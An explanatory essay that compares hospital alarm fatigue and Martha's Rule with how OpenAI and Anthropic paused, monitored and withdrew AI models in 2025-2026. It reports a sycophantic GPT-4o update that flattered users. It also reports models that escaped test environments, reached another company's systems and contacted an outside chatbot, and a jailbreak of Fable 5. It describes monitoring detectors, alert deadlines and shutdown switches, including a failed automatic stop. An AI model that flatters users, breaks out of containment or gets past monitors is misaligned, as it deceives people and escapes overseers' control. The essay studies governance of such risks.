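*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the monitors in the adult intensive care units at UCSF, the university whose children's hospital treated Pablo Garcia. Sensors measure heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. If a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor raises a *parameter alarm*. UCSF's default limits for heart rate were 50 and 130 beats per minute. A *rhythm alarm* comes from software that checks the heartbeat for dangerous patterns, and a *technical alarm* reports a fault such as a loose wire.

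Less urgent alarms beep once or twice, or only show a message on the screen. The most urgent ones beep until someone silences them. A patient brushing their teeth can set one off, because the movement disturbs the signal.

### Silencing an alarm

Medical alarms follow IEC 60601-1-8, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Staff can quieten a monitor in several ways, only some of which end automatically.

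| Action | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the sound | The noise, but not the warning on the screen | After a set time |
| Pause the alarm | The noise and the warning | After a set time |
| Switch off the sound | The noise, but not the warning on the screen | When someone switches it back on |
| Switch off the alarm | The noise and the warning | When someone switches it back on |
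| Acknowledge the alarm | The noise of alarms active at that moment | When the problem ends or, in a timed version, after a set time if that is sooner |
| Change the limit | Alarms for readings the new limit allows | When someone changes it again |

Acknowledging an alarm is the safest way to silence it, because a new problem will still set off an alarm. IEC (2020), the latest amendment to the standard, specifies that acknowledging affects only the alarms active when the nurse presses the button. Switching an alarm off is riskier, since a nurse who does so while washing a patient may forget to switch it back on.

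A *reminder signal* sounds or flashes at intervals while an alarm is silenced, so that staff don't forget about it. An amendment by IEC (2006) covered both these reminders and controls that silence every alarm at once. Later guidance, IEC (2017), offers wording for requiring reminders on particular kinds of equipment, so whether a nurse gets one depends partly on the device.

Some hospitals turn off all sound at the bedside because the alarms go to a nurses' station instead. If the connection to the station fails, a rule requires the bedside monitor to turn its own sound back on, so no one has to remember to do it.

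The standard does not require a monitor to keep a log for the hospital. If a monitor does keep one, the log must include every change to the alarm settings, and nobody may edit or delete an entry. The control-room logs at Watts Bar, by contrast, left out the whole event. A monitor's log can still have gaps, because the monitor may stop analysing a signal while that signal's alarm is paused or off. The hospital then cannot tell from the log whether the patient was in danger during that time.

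### How many alarms are false?

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from UCSF's 77 adult intensive care beds in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 rhythm alarms, of six kinds, against the patients' heart tracings and other signals, and judged 88.8% of them false. For example, an alarm that the heart had stopped was false if the patient's blood pressure had not dropped. The 88.8% figure does not apply to all 187 alarms, because many were not rhythm alarms. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

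UCSF had caused some of the noise itself by changing the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from the manufacturer's default of a silent message to a beep. Some patients have atrial fibrillation all the time, so their monitors kept beeping about a condition the staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommended an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops.

A good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous rhythm occurs in 10 of every 10,000 hours of monitoring. The monitor detects it 99% of the time but raises a false alarm in 2% of the safe hours.

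True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Share of alarms that are true: 9.9 / (9.9 + 200) ≈ 5%

The monitor is correct for 98% of the hours, but 95% of its alarms are false. The table compares three changes the hospital could make.

| Per 10,000 hours | Dangers detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9.9 of 10 | 200 | 5% |
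| Better sensors: false alarms in 1% of safe hours | 9.9 of 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wider limits: detects 90%, false alarms in 0.5% of safe hours | 9 of 10 | 50 | 15% |
| Original monitor, only patients at 50 times the risk | 495 of 500 | 190 | 72% |

Monitoring only high-risk patients most improves the share of alarms that are real, but it leaves patients wrongly classed as low-risk without an alarm. Wider limits remove three-quarters of the false alarms but miss one danger in ten. That may be worthwhile if false alarms make nurses miss real ones. For example, if nurses missed a tenth of the real alarms from the original monitor and none from the quieter one, they would catch about nine in ten dangers with either.

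### Do nurses respond more slowly?

In 2010 a patient at a US hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue. To study how nurses usually respond to alarms, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and reported the results in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015).

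The researchers counted an alarm as needing action if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. By this test, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care needed no action, as did 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms when no clinician was in the room, and grouped these alarms by how many needless ones the same patient had had in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more needless alarms, both in intensive care and on the ward.

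The delay may have been a sensible judgement about one patient. A nurse who has repeatedly answered a child's alarm and found only a loose sensor has reason to expect the same next time. Ancker and colleagues found something similar with repeated electronic reminders. However, the alarm can sound the same for a real emergency as for a loose sensor.

Bonafide's group then ran a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), with 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. This time, the number of recent needless alarms made no difference to response time after adjustment for other factors. Nurses typically responded to alarms for deadly rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with about ten minutes for other alarms. Response times also rose by about 15% with each hour of the shift, from 6 minutes in the second hour to 14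 in the eighth.

The second study weakens the claim that needless alarms by themselves make nurses slower. Tiredness or a growing list of tasks may matter more. Either would make mistakes more likely as the day goes on.

### What alarm-reduction programmes achieved

Boston Medical Center cut the number of audible alarms on a heart ward by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe the six-week pilot in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits and silenced alarms that used to beep and then reset by themselves. It also changed some of the remaining alarms so that they sounded until a nurse responded.

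The hospital reported no harm from missed heart problems, but the pilot had no comparison ward and, at six weeks, was too short to detect a rare harm. If the new settings caused one missed emergency a year, the chance of one occurring during the pilot would be only about one in nine.

Hospitals can also delay an alarm briefly to see whether the problem passes. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay might have prevented most of them. But help for a baby whose oxygen really was falling would have come 30 seconds later, and some alarms may have been short because a nurse stepped in.

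Programmes that rely on changing staff behaviour have had smaller effects. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) compared intensive care nurses' responses before and after they received a manual. The share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so they still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half. Bonafide and colleagues' *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018) was a randomized trial at a children's hospital in which staff on some units met to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Those patients' alarms became less frequent, but the units' overall rates did not fall significantly.

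The evidence that hospitals can reduce alarms is fairly good, but the evidence that this helps patients is weak. Paine and colleagues, in a 2016 review of 32 studies, considered wider alarm limits and short alarm delays promising but unproven. Most programmes made several changes at once and compared the same ward before and after, so it is hard to tell which change worked. They also mostly counted alarms rather than harm to patients. Deaths from missed alarms are rare, so a study would need a very large number of patients to show whether a programme prevents them.

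### Passing an unanswered alarm to someone else

A monitor can send its alarms to a device the nurse carries. Under the IEC standard, a system designed to receive replies must let the nurse accept or reject responsibility for an alarm. If the nurse does neither within a set time, the system records that nobody is responding. It can then redirect the alarm to the next person on a list, such as a second nurse and then the nurse in charge. This does not depend on the first nurse admitting to being too busy or the second noticing that a colleague needs help.

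A system that cannot confirm delivery, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning not to rely on it for alarms. Accepting an alarm may also silence it. If a nurse accepts one on the way to the patient and then gets called elsewhere, the alarm could stay silent, so it would be safer for the sound to return after a set time if the problem continues.

Escalating unanswered alarms also increases the number that other staff receive. At UCSF's rate, a nurse with two patients would have 374 audible alarms a day. If a fifth went unanswered, a colleague would receive about 75 on top of their own, most of them probably needless. A hospital should therefore reduce its false alarms before it introduces escalation.

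### Martha's Rule

Sometimes no alarm sounds, or staff have seen the patient but disagree with the family about how ill they are. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Her family had warned hospital staff that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier (NHS England, 2026). NHS England, which oversees the country's public health service, began introducing Martha's Rule in February 2024, after a campaign by her parents.

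Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Any staff member who thinks a patient is deteriorating, and that colleagues are not responding, can ask a different team for a review. Patients and families can ask for the same review. The reviewers did not make the disputed decision, whereas hospitals that use the two-challenge rule send an ignored nurse to a supervisor, who may side with the doctor.

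NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. These two groups made up almost a fifth of all calls. More than a third of the calls unrelated to acute deterioration were about other medical problems, such as a delayed test or drug, so not all of the remaining calls were false alarms.

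Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a later total of more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, with 1,678 in July, the most of any month. July's calls averaged fewer than two a week at each of about 220 hospital sites, so the review teams face little risk of the overload that bedside monitors cause.

Families and staff may be noticing things that routine measurements miss. Hospitals calculate an *early warning score* from signs such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 81% of these cases the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those patients were then transferred or had their treatment changed.

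NHS England takes this as a sign that the rule finds patients whom the score would have missed. It also advises caution, because it collected the figures to manage the programme, not to compare methods. Some of these patients might have had the same treatment a few hours later without a call. Doctors may also be more willing to change a patient's care when a worried family has called them in. The figures do not show how many deaths the rule has prevented, if any.

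A family can call the team more than once about the same patient. Repeated calls are less dangerous than repeated requests to lift a safety stop, because agreeing too readily leads only to an unnecessary review. Each review is another chance to notice that the patient is getting worse. If one review missed 20% of patients who were getting worse, two independent reviews would miss only 4%. The main risk is that unnecessary calls would take the team away from sicker patients, which would matter more if calls became much more common.

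The government extended Martha's Rule to maternity services in June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Emergency departments are due to have it by March 2028. Healthcare Today reports that a pilot at seven hospital trusts received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff. A three-year national study of how hospitals are using the rule began in July 2026.

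## AI companies stopping themselves: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

Under Martha's Rule, a team that did not make the disputed decision reviews the patient's care. When an AI company pauses its own work, its leaders can order the pause, set the conditions for ending it and judge whether the company has met them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update in April 2025 and paused parts of its research twice in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave up a promise to pause. It withdrew two models in June under a government order, and said in August that it did not need to pause.

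### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were geared too much towards pleasing users. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

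Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

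The automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their concern. OpenAI considered holding the update back on their judgement alone but decided to trust the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

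The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it believes these ratings helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test also counted such ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the test was unlikely to catch the fault. The barcode scan before Pablo Garcia's overdose had a similar weakness, because it compared the tablets with an order that was already wrong.

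Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the O-rings either, but he had photographs of soot. The testers' feeling that the chatbot was slightly off was much vaguer evidence, and they may have felt the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI did not report how often that had happened, so it is hard to say how much weight the testers' feeling deserved.

OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A company can reverse a chatbot update much faster than an airline can replace a grounded fleet, so a mistaken launch is easier to correct, although reversing it cannot undo what users did on the model's advice.

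OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial with volunteers before release. Testers' impressions could be enough to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good. But OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so whoever approves the launch can still decide that the testers' doubts are too slight.

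### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both as reasons for slowing down.

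Much of the paused work was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The pause lasted longer for some work than for other work.

| Work | What OpenAI did | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which strong models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused them immediately after the July incident | Some had resumed after individual review |
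| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks | The two-week pause was over |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | Still on hold |
| Training and testing of Astra | Required the strictest security | Some continued, but many jobs remained paused |

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI did not name the people who ordered the pause or those who decided what could resume.

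Most of the conditions for resuming were engineering changes. Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, and the network had to be designed so that no single security failure could let a model reach the internet. Astra jobs could restart as engineers moved them to systems that met the new standard, starting with safety research. An outsider with access could check most of this. The condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that a model behaves as its developers intend, but did not say how much would be enough. The NRC had the same difficulty with its December deadline for Davis-Besse.

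It is also unclear how far OpenAI followed its own rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Some training of Astra continued in August. The rule may have allowed this, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides what they should be. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, it was still rewriting the document when it announced the pause. OpenAI was therefore working out the conditions for lifting a stop while it had a commercial reason to lift it, since both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

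To its credit, OpenAI tightened security when Astra might have reached the threshold. It did not confirm that the model had reached it until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Thiokol's engineers would have won their argument under a rule that called for action before a danger was confirmed. OpenAI has since released Astra.

### Thirty minutes to disprove an alert

The August announcement also described a rule for stopping individual runs. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a *token* (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.

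If a model has probably broken through an important security barrier, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first warning sign without anyone missing a target.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, because being unsure is a reason to stop. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, Sheron asked whether anyone thought the reactor was unsafe, so staff who were unsure had no reason to raise a hand. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers, which gives researchers an interest in keeping it narrow. If most alerts are false, the people who receive them may start dismissing them quickly, as doctors do with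 drug warnings.

A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

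If the 30 minutes began with the alert, the teams should have paused the run within 45 minutes of the behaviour starting, and they were roughly two hours late. The rule covers only probable breaches of important barriers, but a model that reaches the internet from an environment meant to keep it offline would seem to qualify. The detectors and the paging worked, but the teams did not pause the run in time. A hospital has the same problem when a nurse acknowledges an alarm but does not get to the patient.

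### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI responded by pausing training and testing of its most capable models, along with other runs in which those models used tools. It said work would resume after it had confirmed that its fixes worked and tried harder to break them. It published these conditions during the pause, which made it more awkward to resume just because people were tired of waiting. The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added blocks in two independent layers, so that a model that got past one would still have to get past the other.

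OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned instead to start a new run with changes intended to make the model better behaved. Giving up the old run removed one argument for a quick restart, that stopping wastes the work already done. The FAA had faced that kind of pressure over Boeing's finished wings. OpenAI still decided for itself when the fixes were good enough.

OpenAI also built a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The order goes to the shared computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay arises because those computers store permission to run and recheck it only after a short time, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news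 report. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. But the 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to intervene. In September, a faster switch would have saved two and a half hours only if the person who acknowledged the alert had used it immediately. OpenAI has therefore also set runs to stop automatically when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

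### A review before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the whole system. A model goes through three stages, and may move to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees doing ordinary work | The model's own good behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
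| Release | The public and other organizations | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse |

The review before internal use matters because the models employees use can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI regards starting internal use as a major change in risk. Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, could argue that Boeing was free to build whatever it liked, since the FAA would check an aircraft before delivery. An undelivered aircraft in a factory endangers few people, but an AI model can attack another company while its developer is still testing it, so a review just before release would come too late to prevent such an attack.

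If the evidence for a model falls short, OpenAI may stop training it or decide not to release it, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company would like that evidence presented as a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already use safety cases. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that it should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models.

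A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed and lets objectors challenge a specific step in the argument. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new generation of models may behave in ways nobody has yet studied. Until OpenAI can write complete ones, its reviewers will have to decide how large a gap in the argument to accept.

### Who can stop, restart or overrule

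OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published a second framework in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The older document is also the one that sets out who makes decisions.

| At OpenAI | Powers |
|---|---|
| Any employee | Report a suspected breach of the framework; ask for a summary of the test results and the advice given |
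| Safety, security and research teams | Pause a run after a serious alert |
| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Ask for more tests; recommend safeguards, release or delay |
| The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Make the final decision |
| The board of directors | Reverse that decision |

OpenAI states that its leaders may decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a decision or "filibuster" it by refusing to finish. Leaders also appoint the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and to stay on, a member who kept advising against releases would need those same leaders to reappoint them. Under the framework, the group is to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. These rules give members reasons to soften their advice, though they don't prove that any member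 has done so.

The board is a stronger check because it can reverse the chief executive. One of its committees oversees safety and can demand reports. But no published rule requires the chief executive to refer a case to the board after rejecting the group's advice. The board could be in the position of Moore and Aldrich at NASA, who had the authority to stop the Challenger launch but did not know there was a dispute.

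Neither of OpenAI's published frameworks includes a procedure for appealing against a pause or a decision to end one. They also do not limit how often a team may ask to restart a run, or require new evidence with each request. OpenAI may have unreleased internal rules on this. It does have a rule for disagreements over whether to make an incident public. Any employee can propose doing so, and the advisory group decides if people disagree.

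OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a useful requirement that the company write down why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. The acceptance could then, in effect, expire if one of those conditions occurred. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a model because it could not reach the internet, an employee who saw it do so could point to the company's own reasoning. The conditions would need to be that specific to help much.

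In November, OpenAI also began a pilot in which staff from four outside research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. These assessors depend less on OpenAI's leaders than the advisory group does, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive still makes the final decision unless the board steps in.

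Anthropic's arrangements have been broadly similar. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. Staff could report breaches anonymously. Like OpenAI's, that policy had no procedure for appealing against a pause and no limit on repeated requests to lift one.

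### When competitors go ahead

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development among the features that AI companies' policies share. A company that keeps such a promise may fall behind one that never made it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken this into account.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities, the two danger levels in its framework, without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more careful than the other developer.

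A reasonable argument for this clause is that withholding dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same help from a competitor's model. But the last condition is weak, because OpenAI would only have to be slightly more careful than the least careful company. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's lower standard to justify lowering its own, much as NASA's engineers compared each damaged O-ring with the one before. The duty to announce the change would at least make this decline in standards visible, whereas NASA's senior officials did not see the decline at their own agency.

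Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Since 2023 it had promised not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. On this view, if careful companies stop, less careful competitors determine how fast AI develops, and the companies that stopped lose the chance to study the most advanced models. According to *Time*, the new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

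Kaplan's argument may be right about a long pause by one company. But Anthropic will nearly always have a competitor close behind, so the same argument could excuse it from almost any pause. Nuclear plant owners have an all-purpose argument too, that shutting down carries its own risks, but the NRC makes them support it case by case. Anthropic's leaders judge for themselves whether the company is ahead and how serious the danger is.

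On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause the following Tuesday. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Axios reported that the company maintained its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause.

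OpenAI paused twice within about two months and still released Astra, which is some evidence that a company can stop alone and stay competitive. But both pauses were short and partial, so we can infer little from them about whether a company could stop for a year.

Competitors could avoid the problem by pausing together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was time to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries", Forlini reported. A joint pause carries legal risks, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down, and his support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

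### Staff who want to stop

The risk of losing researchers can also counter production pressure at an AI company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. Several senior safety staff had already left. Skilled researchers can easily find other jobs, so their threat to leave carries more weight than an objection from a first officer or a nurse.

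The published procedures give less power to employees who object but stay. OpenAI employees can report a breach of the company's safety framework, but someone who thinks the framework itself allows too much has no breach to report. An FAA engineer who believes managers have wrongly approved a design can at least appeal and get a written decision with reasons.

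## The US government's hold on Anthropic's models, June 2026

OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, but Anthropic could not. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and ended in a negotiated settlement, parts of which are still secret.

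### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic had released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both were versions of one model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger protection against misuse.

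Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards, known as a *jailbreak*, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

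Accounts of what followed differ. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gives the administration's version, that officials spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and turned to export controls only as a last resort, after chief executive Dario Amodei refused. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic had said at the launch that no safeguard was perfect.

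An *export control* requires a government licence before anyone sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing an export control on both models. The control covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off every user.

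### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As far as the company knew, it consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also used Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If weaker models already offered attackers the same help, withdrawing Fable would not have made anyone much safer.

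That comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had asked Fable to do. A method that gets a harmless answer past the safeguards might also work for a dangerous one, and officials who had heard about it on Thursday could hardly have ruled that out by Friday. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But it also expected someone to find one eventually.

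Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the government has not published any test results. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). A US official also told Axios that the government had run tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Unless the government releases the results, outsiders cannot tell whether it found something worse than Amazon did.

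### The settlement

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

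In return, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms are still undisclosed.

Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the need to take the models offline is less clear.

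By then officials had new evidence, but they were also under pressure from customers, foreign allies and members of Congress. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led them to lift the controls. Without a published explanation, the public cannot tell how far the evidence justified that decision or how much the pressure influenced it.

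### What the order left out

Lutnick gave a very general reason in writing. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not explain what had created that risk. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

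The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic could apply for a licence in the meantime. Licences might have worked for a few foreign employees or partners, but they were not a practical way to restore access to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Lutnick also set no condition for lifting the order, so the burden of proof had moved to Anthropic without the company knowing what it had to prove. The eventual fix, a classifier that blocks one technique regardless of who uses it, only loosely matched the order's stated concern with foreign military intelligence.

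No neutral reviewer was involved either. CAISI, which tested the safeguards, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Commerce's export regulations let companies appeal many decisions, but appeals go to the under secretary in charge of export controls, then Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter.

A court would have been more independent, and the government's legal case had weaknesses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies three times, most recently in 2014, that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not yet have that power. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger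 needs a more ambitious argument, such as that Commerce exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on that ground, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

Members of Congress asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Commerce had never sent a private letter this broad, although according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* it often sends such letters, usually to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

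### A voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

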